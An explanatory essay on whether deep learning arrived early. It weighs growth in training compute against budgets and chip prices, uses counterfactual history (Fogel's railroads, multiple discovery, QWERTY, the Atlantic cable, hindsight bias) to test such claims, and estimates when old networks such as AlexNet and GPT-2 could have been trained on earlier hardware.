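Training compute can grow because each dollar buys more of it or because people spend more. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. Better performance per dollar contributes about 0.6 doublings a year and larger budgets about 1.8, so spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found somewhat slower growth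 in the cost of the largest models, which would put spending's share at about two-thirds.

A rise of 49% a year means that performance per dollar doubles about every 20 months, the same as the doubling time of training compute before 2010. This fits one explanation of the break. Training compute grew only as fast as computers became cheaper while budgets stayed roughly level, then grew faster once budgets began to rise, although prices kept falling at about the same pace.

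The evidence for steady prices is indirect, because Epoch AI's price figure begins in 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat from then until the middle of 2024, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. For the 2010s, the hardware that researchers used is better evidence, and OpenAI describes it for several systems.

| System | GPUs | Days of training | Top speed of each GPU (trillion operations a second) |
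|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 5–6 | 1.6 |
| Seq2Seq, a translation system (2014) | 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Xception, an image network (2016) | 60 | 30 | 8.5 |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | 800 | 28 | 4.2 |

Neural Architecture Search used 400 times as many GPUs as AlexNet, for five times as long, but each GPU was less than three times as fast. Almost all of the increase in compute therefore came from using more chips for longer. The comparison slightly overstates the trend, because the project divided its compute among 12,800 small networks to find a good design.

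OpenAI also concluded that training compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Money alone would not have been enough, because splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns between 2014 and 2016. Very large runs therefore had limited value until researchers found better ways to divide the work. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

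Cost estimates for particular systems are rough. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's belief in 2018 that the hardware used for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Even so, all three estimates far exceed the cost of running two GPUs for a week.

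### More compute is not the same as more capability

AlexNet and AlphaGo were much further ahead in compute than in capability. AlexNet was about 17 years ahead of earlier image recognition programs in compute, but only three to six years ahead in ImageNet results. AlphaGo was more than 30 years ahead in compute, but only three to five years ahead of the long-run trend in the strength of Go programs.

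Leads in compute are so large partly because the old trend was slow. A researcher in 1995 could have gained 11 years on that trend by running the same program a hundred times as long, even if the extra time produced nothing useful.

Some important systems needed very little compute. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus used about a seventh of what AlexNet had used seven years earlier. Such systems barely affect the trend because Sevilla and colleagues left out those that used unusually little compute for their time, several of which came from new areas such as poker.

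Compute was still important. Epoch AI estimates that larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. But compute alone doesn't measure progress, because scale doesn't account for the remaining third, and better training methods change how much compute a given result requires.

The choice of early systems is another weakness. People remember the 19 systems from before 2010 partly because neural networks later succeeded, and a historian writing in 2005 might have picked others. The record also leaves out expert systems, which follow rules written by people and received much of the investment in AI in earlier decades. OpenAI reports that the booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on training compute, but it counted only systems that learn. Flat spending on those systems doesn't show that nobody was willing to pay for AI.

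Sevilla's team expects a larger sample to change its results only slightly. The doubling times before and after the break differ by a factor of more than three, so a larger sample would probably have to be very different from the current one to remove the break.

### Did the money come before or after the results?

Larger budgets could have caused deep learning's arrival only if they came before it, and they mostly didn't. Of the 16 systems Epoch AI lists from May 2010 through AlexNet, at least 15 came from universities and public research institutes. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two GPUs. Its 17-year lead over the old trend cost very little, which suggests that earlier researchers had been using much less computing power than they could afford.

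A hardware overhang is computing power that is already affordable but that a method does not yet use. Epoch AI suggests that one existed between 2010 and 2018, and that researchers quickly expanded into it after discovering that deep networks improved with scale. In its account, growth in training compute slowed once a run needed more than about 10²² FLOP, because runs of that size required large dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits both the low cost of AlexNet and the slowdown around 2018. If it is right, some of the rapid growth after 2010 came from researchers catching up with what they could already have done.

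The large budgets came later, mostly from companies that had seen deep learning succeed, and its success has kept bringing in money since. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include more than training, so they don't show how much the cost of a single training run has risen.

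Spending is therefore partly an effect of deep learning's success, so we cannot count it as an independent cause. If we imagine that budgets stayed flat after 2012, we also have to explain why companies would have ignored AlexNet.

Larger budgets are a more plausible reason that later systems came early. Suppose that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year. If nobody had been willing to spend more than $1 million, the training run would have come about four years later. A limit of $100,000 would have delayed it by about ten years, and a limit of $10,000 by about 15. These delays are probably too long, because they assume that nobody would have found a way to train an equally good model with less computing. They are still much shorter than GPT-3's 44-year lead over the old compute trend, because even $10,000 in 2020 would have bought far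 more computing than that trend predicted.

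## How historians and forecasters test claims about what would have happened

Nobody can observe when GPT-3 would have appeared if budgets had stayed small, so any estimate of the delay depends on assumptions. Historians and economists have argued about such claims for decades. In their best-known case, a study of American railroads, the estimated delay ranges from three months to more than ten years, depending heavily on which substitutes for railroads the researcher allows.

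An advance can come far ahead of a trend even if the people who made it hardly changed when it came. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which put the speed of the crossing more than a century ahead of the trend set by ships. But the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the flight, and Grace notes that a series of competitors were preparing for it. If Alcock and Brown had stayed at home, someone else would probably have made the flight before long, and the jump in speed would have been about as large.

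An event can also happen exactly on trend even if its timing depended on a single cause. Suppose the price of computer chips halves every two years, but only because some company makes a breakthrough every two years. Removing any one breakthrough would delay everything that depends on it, even though each arrives on schedule.

We also can't use a trend to separate the effects of causes that arrived together. AlexNet used both GPUs and a very large set of labelled photographs, and its lead over earlier ImageNet results doesn't show how much each contributed. To measure how much earlier a cause made an event happen, we have to estimate when the event would have happened without it, and nearly all the uncertainty is in that date.

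### Six tests for a counterfactual

Many historians have distrusted counterfactual reasoning. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, describes how the historian E. H. Carr dismissed "what if" history as a parlour game. Carr thought it was arbitrary in its choice of turning points, speculative about what followed from them, and too easily bent to support what the historian already believed. Levy shares the last concern and warns against "counterfactuals of convenience". But he points out that nearly every causal statement contains a counterfactual, because saying that one thing caused another implies that the outcome would probably have been different without it. Historians who want to explain why something happened therefore need a way to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones.

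The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They wrote about wars and diplomacy, but the tests apply equally well to inventions.

Historians and forecasters first ask for clarity about what changes and which outcome it affects, preferably with one cause changing at a time. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, shows why this is harder than it sounds by asking what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If he had skipped the shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have had bread. He thinks the solution is to imagine the oatmeal gone and the rest of the kitchen unchanged. In longer histories, one also has to say which later events stay fixed. For example, a claim about Finland without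 the Winter War of 1939–40 is unclear unless it says whether Finland still sides with Germany afterwards.

The assumptions must also be compatible with each other, a requirement Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability. Their example is the economist Robert Fogel's argument that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads, partly because the internal combustion engine would have been invented earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that if a theory of invention predicts cars fifty years earlier because people need transport, it should also predict railroads. Virmajoki replies that we can imagine removing the railroads without changing our theories of invention. This seems right if the aim is to measure how much railroads were worth. It doesn't help if the question is whether railroads could have failed to appear, because the theory that predicts cars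 is then a reason to doubt that they could.

Under another test, the "minimal-rewrite rule", the starting point should change as few well-established facts as possible. A world in which an assassin misses is easier to reason about than one in which Napoleon has missiles. Virmajoki thinks the rule is useful in practice, because the further a scenario departs from history, the fewer comparable cases there are to learn from. He doesn't accept it as universal, though, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause. A scenario in which DeepMind chooses a different game passes this test easily, while one in which nobody ever builds a graphics chip changes the history of several industries.

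Tetlock and Belkin also want the reasoning to agree with established theory. This test rules out little when theories conflict, and they admit they find it disturbing that each school of thought can produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and would work out what each theory implies, then map the range of possible histories. For a claim about how many years early deep learning arrived, that would mean giving one estimate for each theory instead of a single figure.

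A claim about what would have happened should also agree with known statistics. Someone who says that an invention would have taken another thirty years without its inventor should check how long second inventors usually take. But the statistics may be poor. Tetlock and Belkin mention the theory that democracies do not fight one another, which other scholars have criticised for its samples, its definitions and its failure to separate democracy from other causes.

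The last test, projectability, involves finding consequences of a claim that can be checked elsewhere in the real world. For example, Christiano suggested using the chess record to test whether neglect explains AlphaGo's jump. Virmajoki points out that a failed prediction doesn't always refute the theory behind it, because some other assumption needed to make the prediction may be wrong.

Levy's own criteria add two points that matter a great deal for technology. He favours short-term predictions, and he wants historians to consider whether people's actions would have returned history to its original course. In the history of invention, those people are mostly rivals, customers and investors, who will look for another way to get what they want.

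### Fogel's railroads

Fogel went further than most historians by putting numbers on both the loss from doing without railroads and the substitutes for them. When he began, historians regarded railroads as indispensable to American growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962), he accepted that railroads had overtaken boats in carrying freight. Boats carried six times as much as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. He pointed out that if canals could do nearly the same job, a slightly lower price would have been enough to move most freight to rail. The switch shows that railroads were cheaper or better, but the gain could have been small.

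Fogel measured the gain by the "social saving," which he defined as the extra cost of sending exactly the same goods between the same places in the same year without railroads.

social saving = (cost per ton without railroads − cost per ton with them) × tons shipped

He started with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from the big markets of the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. He assumed there were no railroads, so boats on rivers, lakes and canals carried the goods, and wagons served towns away from the water. The table shows his calculation.

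| Extra cost without railroads | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Freight charges (water was cheaper than rail) | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks of food in the East and South | 48 |
| Wagons to towns away from the water | 20 |
| Canal and river works that freight charges did not cover | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The fourth row shows how Fogel dealt with the two most obvious drawbacks of boats, which were slow and could not use many routes for about five months of the year. Earlier writers had treated these drawbacks as decisive without calculating their cost. He assumed that merchants would have kept five extra months' supply for the closed season and one more to allow for slow boats. Six months' trade was worth about $297 million. Tying up that much money at 6% interest would have cost $18 million a year, and storage another $30 million.

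The $70 million total was 0.6% of the gross national product (GNP) of about $12 billion, and Fogel rounded that share up to "about 1 per cent". The result doesn't depend much on the exact freight rates. Even if the railroads had carried everything for free, the saving would have been only 1.3% of GNP.

Fogel converted the loss into time in a footnote. He reckoned that losing 1% of national income would have delayed development by about three months, if the economy otherwise saved and invested as before. This implies growth of about 4% a year, since an economy growing at that rate adds about 1% in three months.

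In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel added the shorter journeys between farms and local markets. Railroads mattered most on these journeys because the alternative was often a horse and wagon. Leunig (2010) reports in *Social savings* that replacing wagons accounted for 85% of the saving on Fogel's most direct measure. The main lines contributed much less than you would expect from their traffic, since many ran beside good water routes. Albert Fishlow, who studied an earlier period, attributed only 8% of the railroads' total saving to the main lines.

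Fogel's estimate for these shorter journeys depended on which substitutes he assumed, as the economic historian Lance Davis explains in a review essay on the book. With only the existing waterways and roads, the estimate was 2.8% of GNP. A second method, based on the value of farmland that would have been too remote to use, gave 2.1%. Fogel then considered what people would have built without railroads. He planned 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles, checking their routes and gradients on detailed maps. With these canals and better roads, the two estimates fell to 1.2% and 1.0%. His upper estimate for all freight was 4.7% of GNP, and he did not include passenger travel.

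### The main objections

Fogel assumed that boats would have charged about the same in 1890 if they had carried all the freight. With more traffic, the canals might have become congested and expensive, or larger vessels might have made them cheaper. Leunig considers this a serious criticism, because it is hard to estimate the costs of an old technology long after people stopped trying to improve it. The Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* reports that the economist Thomas Holmes questions Fogel's assumption that water transport would have been competitive. Without railroads to undercut them, canal owners might have had less reason to keep prices low or improve their service.

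Fogel also assumed that people would ship the same quantity of goods, which overstates the loss. People ship less when transport costs more, and they don't lose the full extra cost on goods they decide not to send. Fogel later calculated that allowing for a plausible drop in demand would cut his estimate of the agricultural saving by 28%.

Other critics think the loss was much larger because cheap transport changed the rest of the economy. The economist Paul David suggested that industries might have become more efficient as they grew, which could make the benefits ten times Fogel's estimate. David gave no examples of such industries, but Leunig offers the mail-order company Sears. By 1897 its catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products, a scale that depended on fast and reliable delivery across the country.

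Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate an effect of this kind from census records. They find that American manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. They take the gap as a sign that factories were too small, for example because owners could not borrow enough to expand. When railroads gave a county better access to markets, its factories grew, and each extra dollar spent on inputs produced more than a dollar of goods. Fogel's calculation leaves out this gain because it counts only savings on transport.

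Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads if the population had stayed the same. Adding the 2.7% they take from Fogel for transport costs brings the loss to 8.2%, about three times his estimate. If lower wages had led fewer people to come to the United States, they estimate that the loss would have reached 27%. They also find that Fogel's extra canals would have recovered only a small share of the loss.

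The table below converts each loss into a delay, using the 4% growth rate that Fogel's footnote implies. The conversion is rough because it treats lost productivity as lost income and assumes growth would have continued at the same pace.

| Railroads removed from | Substitutes and other assumptions | Loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance farm trade | Boats, with some wagons (Fogel) | 1% | 3 months |
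| All freight | Boats and wagons (Fogel's upper estimate) | 4.7% | 15 months |
| Whole economy | Boats and wagons, same population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 8.2% | 2 years |
| Whole economy | Boats and wagons, smaller population (Hornbeck and Rotemberg) | 27% | 8 years |
| Long-distance farm trade | Wagons only | Over a third | Over 10 years |

The first and last rows show the effect of substitutes most clearly, because they differ only in whether boats are available. Leunig takes both figures from Fogel's 1962 work. The wagons-only figure overstates the real loss, because nobody would have paid more to ship a crop than it was worth. Still, a historian who forgot about canals could have concluded in good faith that railroads advanced the American economy by a decade.

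Davis gives three months as the book's finding for railroads in general and says there has been little question about it in the long run. In the 1962 footnote, that figure covered only long-distance trade in farm goods. At the same growth rate, the upper estimate for all freight is over a year, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimates suggest even that may be too low.

Fogel's work is still a good model, even if his number was wrong, because readers can see which substitutes he allowed and change them. Davis also praises him for choosing assumptions that worked against his conclusion, such as making merchants keep the same origins and destinations even though they would have adapted. But Davis faults him for proposing a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes and then assuming the answer instead of solving the problem.

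The same question about substitutes applies to any claim that a technology came early because of one cause. For example, how long deep learning would have been delayed without graphics chips depends on whether researchers could have used large numbers of ordinary processors instead.

### Are inventions inevitable?

When the cause is a person or a research group, the substitutes are other people who might have done the same thing. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist, so someone in a society with boats and steam engines will probably build a steamboat.

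The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, and he suggested that even discoveries with a single known author would usually have been made by others too. Scientists often drop a project when they learn that someone else has published the result, so the second discovery never enters the record. Merton still thought great scientists mattered, because one of them might make many discoveries that would otherwise have needed many people.

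The AI company Mechanize, which aims to automate work, applied this view to its own field in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The essay argues that technologies follow from earlier discoveries in an order that people find rather than choose. It cites simultaneous inventions and the similar technologies and institutions that civilisations developed independently. It concludes that AI will eventually automate the economy whatever any one group decides. This conclusion suits Mechanize's business, so Levy's warning about convenient counterfactuals applies, although that doesn't make it false.

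None of this evidence is much help in judging a difference of ten years. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, but thousands of years apart. That supports the idea that farming was likely to appear eventually, but one region could easily have been early.

Lists of multiple discoveries can also make second discoverers look quicker than they usually are. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, and people independently make each one at random times, on average once every ten years. After a decade, about 37% will have no discoverer, 37% will have one and 26% will have two or more. A historian could then list more than 200 multiple discoveries, even though over a third of the possible discoveries had not been made. For discoveries made exactly twice, the average gap would be about three years. But if we removed the first discoverer of a randomly chosen discovery,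 the average wait for the next would be ten years. The gaps between the pairs are shorter because discoveries with longer gaps have not yet been made a second time.

Merton's argument implies that publication introduces the opposite error. If rivals stop work when they hear of a discovery, some discoveries that seem to have had one discoverer had a second only months behind. To estimate how much later a discovery would otherwise have come, it is better to look for rivals' unfinished work from the time than to count famous cases of simultaneous discovery.

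It can also be unclear what counts as the same discovery. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* describes Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013), which imagines the nineteenth and twentieth centuries without Charles Darwin. Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have emerged, but that natural selection would have played a smaller part or none. On his account, the general idea of evolution depended much less on Darwin than natural selection did.

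### Path dependence

Economists who study path dependence argue that small events can decide which of several technologies wins. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as his example. Manufacturers adopted the layout in the 1870s. Typists then learned it because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines. August Dvorak designed a rival keyboard in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on it gained enough speed to repay the cost of their training within ten days. David argued that QWERTY was by then too well established to displace.

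W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in 1989. In a simple version of his model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each person who chooses a technology makes it worth 0.1 more to everyone who comes later, perhaps because its makers gain experience. Someone who prefers A will choose B once B is more than 20 users ahead, because 20 × 0.1 cancels the difference of 2. After that, everyone chooses B. The winner therefore depends on the order in which the early users happened to arrive, and B can win permanently even if A would have improved more with the same number of users.

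Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly designed and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in it. A later government study, in 1956, found no advantage in retraining typists on his keyboard. In further work they argued that history can influence which technology people use without leaving anyone worse off, and that economists had found few convincing cases of a market stuck with a clearly worse technology that people could have avoided.

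Their reply weakens the claim that inferior technologies win, but a different early history could still have given the keyboard a different layout. The timing of a change depends largely on how big an advantage a new method needs before people will leave the old one. If the advantage is large and easy to demonstrate, an entrenched rival may delay the change by only a few years. If the new method becomes better only after many people have worked on it, the delay could be long, because few people will work on it while it is behind. Neural networks before 2010 may have been in that position.

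The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem's 1997 paper *Historical Contingency* offers a more precise way to state the disagreement. She defines an outcome as contingent to the extent that it is sensitive to earlier conditions. An outcome is close to necessary if many different starting points lead to it, and highly contingent if a small change would have prevented it. Contingency is therefore a matter of degree, and it is separate from whether events have causes. A ball dropped into a bowl ends at the bottom wherever it starts, while a ball balanced on a ridge may roll either way, but the same laws govern both.

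The answer can also depend on how we describe the event. It may have been nearly inevitable that someone would eventually send telegraph messages across the Atlantic, but the date when reliable service began depended much more on what a few people did.

### One man and the Atlantic cable

Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the first Atlantic telegraph cables, is a useful test of how much one person can change a date. The 1858 cable worked for only about a month, and one message of 98 words took 16 hours to send. But it showed that signals could be sent across the ocean, and people celebrated in the streets. A lasting cable took another eight years. Grace attributes most of that time to a lack of support. The final year's delay came after a later cable broke with more than a thousand miles laid, and the promoters had to set up a new company before trying again.

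The smallest change to this history would be for Field to give up after the failure of 1858, leaving someone else to complete an Atlantic cable. Nobody else did so in the next eight years, although the idea was famous and the potential customers were obvious. This suggests that few people were both willing and able to lead the project, so it is plausible that Field brought the cable forward by several years.

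The evidence has gaps, however. Other investors may have stayed out because Field was already raising money for the same route, just as scientists drop a project when someone else is ahead. Grace also hedges the claim because she bases it on a quick reading of Wikipedia. A better test would check how soon other promoters laid long deep-sea cables elsewhere. If they did so within a year or two of 1866, they could probably have laid one across the Atlantic at about the same time.

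Field's case fits Levy's preference for small changes and short-term predictions. We can usefully discuss how the 1860s would have gone without him because the technology, the customers and the sources of money all existed. Projecting the effect of his absence to 1900 would be much harder, and little effect might remain once someone else had laid a cable.

### How well people judge what might have been

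Knowing how events turned out affects even a careful historian's judgement. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

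In a related experiment, Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some groups how it ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to rate the ending they had read as more likely than people who had read no ending did, even when he asked them to ignore it. These experiments are standard demonstrations of hindsight bias. Levy adds that events once thought highly improbable, such as the end of the Cold War, can later seem inevitable.

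Hindsight bias can distort claims about early arrival in either direction. People who know that a technology succeeded may think its success was inevitable and underrate those who made it happen. They may also think the group that succeeded was bound to win and pay too little attention to its rivals, which leads them to overestimate how long the technology would have taken without that group.

Imagining other outcomes in detail can reduce the bias, but Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that it creates another. In experiments published in 2001, they asked experts about events such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Experts who considered alternative endings in more detail judged those endings more likely. When the researchers split a broad possibility into specific scenarios, the probabilities experts gave the scenarios added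 up to more than the probability they gave the whole. For example, someone might give "the crisis leads to war" a 20% chance, but give 10% to each of four ways a war could have started. If only one of the four could happen, that implies a 40% chance of war, although no new evidence has appeared.

A vivid account of what would have happened can persuade us too easily, whether it describes a rival making the same discovery a year later or decades of stagnation. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, then check that the probabilities of the detailed scenarios add up to it.

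Nobody can score these judgements against the truth, which is a harder problem. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried to get around this by measuring how much a change to the past would alter people's views of the future. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, grouped opinion into four schools of thought and estimated the probabilities each school would give to five possible futures. They repeated the estimates for four altered pasts, such as one in which the United States had not invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

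Most of the forecasts barely changed. Among those most worried about China, the estimated chance of Chinese military aggression within ten years fell from 39% to 32% on the assumption that Taiwan had spent more on defence. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that some supposed turning points may not have mattered much. But they inferred the probabilities themselves from what experts had said and written, so the exercise tests whether those beliefs are consistent and cannot show what would really have happened.

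Researchers can score counterfactual forecasts in simulated worlds, because they can go back to an earlier point, change one thing and run the simulation again. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, based its FOCUS programme on this idea. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines a counterfactual forecast as a statement about what would have happened under different circumstances. The agency wanted better ways to learn from intelligence failures, where reviewers often claim that analysts would have avoided a mistake by using another method. It tested forecasting methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

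Scoblic and colleagues report that research in simulated worlds has supported an earlier finding from forecasting contests that the best forecasters can give probabilities that match how often things happen. This is encouraging, though Tetlock co-led the earlier research and their article gives no scores from the simulations. More recently, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) introduced a similar test for AI systems, built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations. The AI system receives a report on the state of the game and predicts what will happen next. For questions about causes, the researchers run pairs of worlds that differ by one intervention and compare the results.

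Forecasting skill in a simulated world may not carry over to the history of technology. Games like Freeciv have a fixed list of inventions and fixed rules about which must come first, so every invention is possible for players to reach. A forecaster can learn from such a game how much one decision delays an invention, but the game's designers have already decided whether there is a different route to it.

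## Reruns and calculations: could it have been done earlier?

Deep learning allows a more direct test than a strategy game does. The old papers still exist, so anyone can run an old method on a new computer, or calculate how long a new method would have taken on an old one. These exercises suggest that the fastest computers of 2005 could have trained AlexNet and even GPT-2. But nobody in 2005 knew how to build either system, and researchers later found the methods through many trials on much cheaper machines.

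"It could have been done earlier" can mean that the work was physically possible on a machine that existed at the time, that someone who wanted the result could have paid for it, or that someone was likely to try, given what people knew then. Arithmetic can settle whether the work was physically possible and give a rough idea of the cost, but it is little help in judging whether anyone was likely to try.

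Reruns and calculations estimate how much sooner deep learning could have come, while most claims about early arrival are about how much later it might have come. The estimates are still relevant to those claims, because it would be odd to call 2012 early if deep learning could easily have arrived in 2002.

### A 1989 network on a modern laptop

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes, one of the earliest practical uses of backpropagation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network from its published description. It had only 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 greyscale images, each 16 pixels square. LeCun's team needed three days on a Sun workstation to go through the images 23 times. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, without using a graphics chip.

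The copy was not exact. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He also had to guess some details of the wiring and the starting weights, and he used a simpler training procedure. His version misread 4.1% of the 2,007 test images, compared with 5.0% for the original.

Karpathy then added newer methods one at a time, keeping the network the same size. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

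| Change | Passes through the images | Test images misread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 | 4.1% |
| A measure of error designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 | 4.4% |
| Adam, a procedure that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments | 23 | 72 | 3.6% |
| Extra copies of the images, shifted by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 | 1.6% |

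Dropout switches off random neurons during training so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. ReLU is a simple rule that keeps a neuron's output if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

Together these changes removed about 60% of the errors. They made training almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. That would have been slow but bearable, so anyone who knew the methods could have built a much better digit reader in 1989.

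After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and turned to more data. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, the plain 1989 network reduced its error to 2.7%, and adding the modern methods brought it to 1.25%. The plain network's longer run required 30 times as much computation as the original and would have taken about three months on the Sun. Karpathy thought further progress would need a larger network, and therefore a faster computer.

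None of this means that anyone could have trained AlexNet in 1989. Training the digit network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, counted the same way as for AlexNet. AlexNet needed more than seven million times as many, which would have taken the Sun workstation about 60,000 years.

The rerun also leaves out the search for the methods, because Karpathy already knew what to try. At 90 seconds a run, his laptop could test 960 variations of the original network in a day. The same tests would have taken nearly eight years on one 1989 workstation.

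Some modern ideas did not help at this size. Switching to ReLU on its own made little difference, although it later became standard in deep networks. Karpathy also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer architecture with less knowledge about images built in, and could not get it to match the 1989 design. A researcher who had thought of either idea in 1989 would have had good reason to drop it.

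### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight asked a similar question about a far larger system. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California for $290 million, was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dynomight took GPT-2's training compute to be about 10²¹ operations, which gives:

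10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or about 41 days

The figure of 10²¹ is a compromise between four estimates, which differ by a factor of 13. The lowest comes from a formula that assumes GPT-2 went through its training text once, though it went through it several times. One of the two highest is the compute that DeepMind used to train a model of the same size on 14 times as much text.

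BlueGene/L would also have run well below full speed, because processors in a large machine spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The table shows the training time at full speed and at a more realistic 30% of full speed.

| Estimate of GPT-2's training compute | Operations | Days at full speed | Days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, one pass through the text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 26 |
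| Unsourced claims about the chips OpenAI used | 8 × 10²⁰ | 33 | 110 |
| Dynomight's round number | 10²¹ | 41 | 138 |
| DeepMind's model; also Sevilla and colleagues' estimate | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 103 | 344 |

Even the slowest case takes less than a year, so the amount of arithmetic was not a barrier. AlexNet would have been much easier to train. One hundredth of BlueGene/L, running at 30% of full speed, could have done it in about six and a half days, roughly as long as two GPUs took in 2012.

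Fitting the network in memory would have been awkward. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and the usual training procedure stores four numbers for each: the weight itself, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that comes to 24 gigabytes. BlueGene/L had more than a thousand times as much memory, but it was divided among 65,536 units with about half a gigabyte each. A team would have had to split the network across at least 50 units and keep them exchanging results. Engineers now do this routinely with much larger models, but in 2005 it would have been a research project of its own.

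By 2006 the web had enough text to train GPT-2, though one of Dynomight's readers doubted it. That year Google published statistics on a trillion words from the web, over a hundred times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI took its 40 gigabytes of text from over eight million web pages, which it chose by looking for links that Reddit users had approved. Reddit opened only in 2005, so a team at that time would have needed another way to pick out good pages. Labelled photographs were a bigger problem, since ImageNet did not appear until 2009.

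If we spread BlueGene/L's price over five years of use, 138 days would have cost about $22 million, not counting electricity and staff. That is expensive, but a government could have paid it for something it badly wanted.

The larger cost would have been the trials before the successful run. Suppose a team needed 100 trials, each a tenth of the size of the final run. They would have occupied all of BlueGene/L for almost four years and cost more than $200 million. Good researchers would save money by starting with much smaller trials, but only if small trials reliably show what will work at full size.

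### Later methods on earlier machines

Studies of algorithmic efficiency estimate how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, or 9 to 11 years of hardware progress if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 20 to 24 months. So a team with 2019 methods and AlexNet's budget could have matched AlexNet between about 2001 and 2003.

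This is probably the best argument that deep learning came a decade late. But it assumes that the team had a million labelled photographs. It also extends the price trend for AlexNet's chips back to a time when GPUs were much harder to use for anything but graphics. And the 2019 methods came out of seven years of work by a large, well-funded field with far faster computers than anyone had in 2002.

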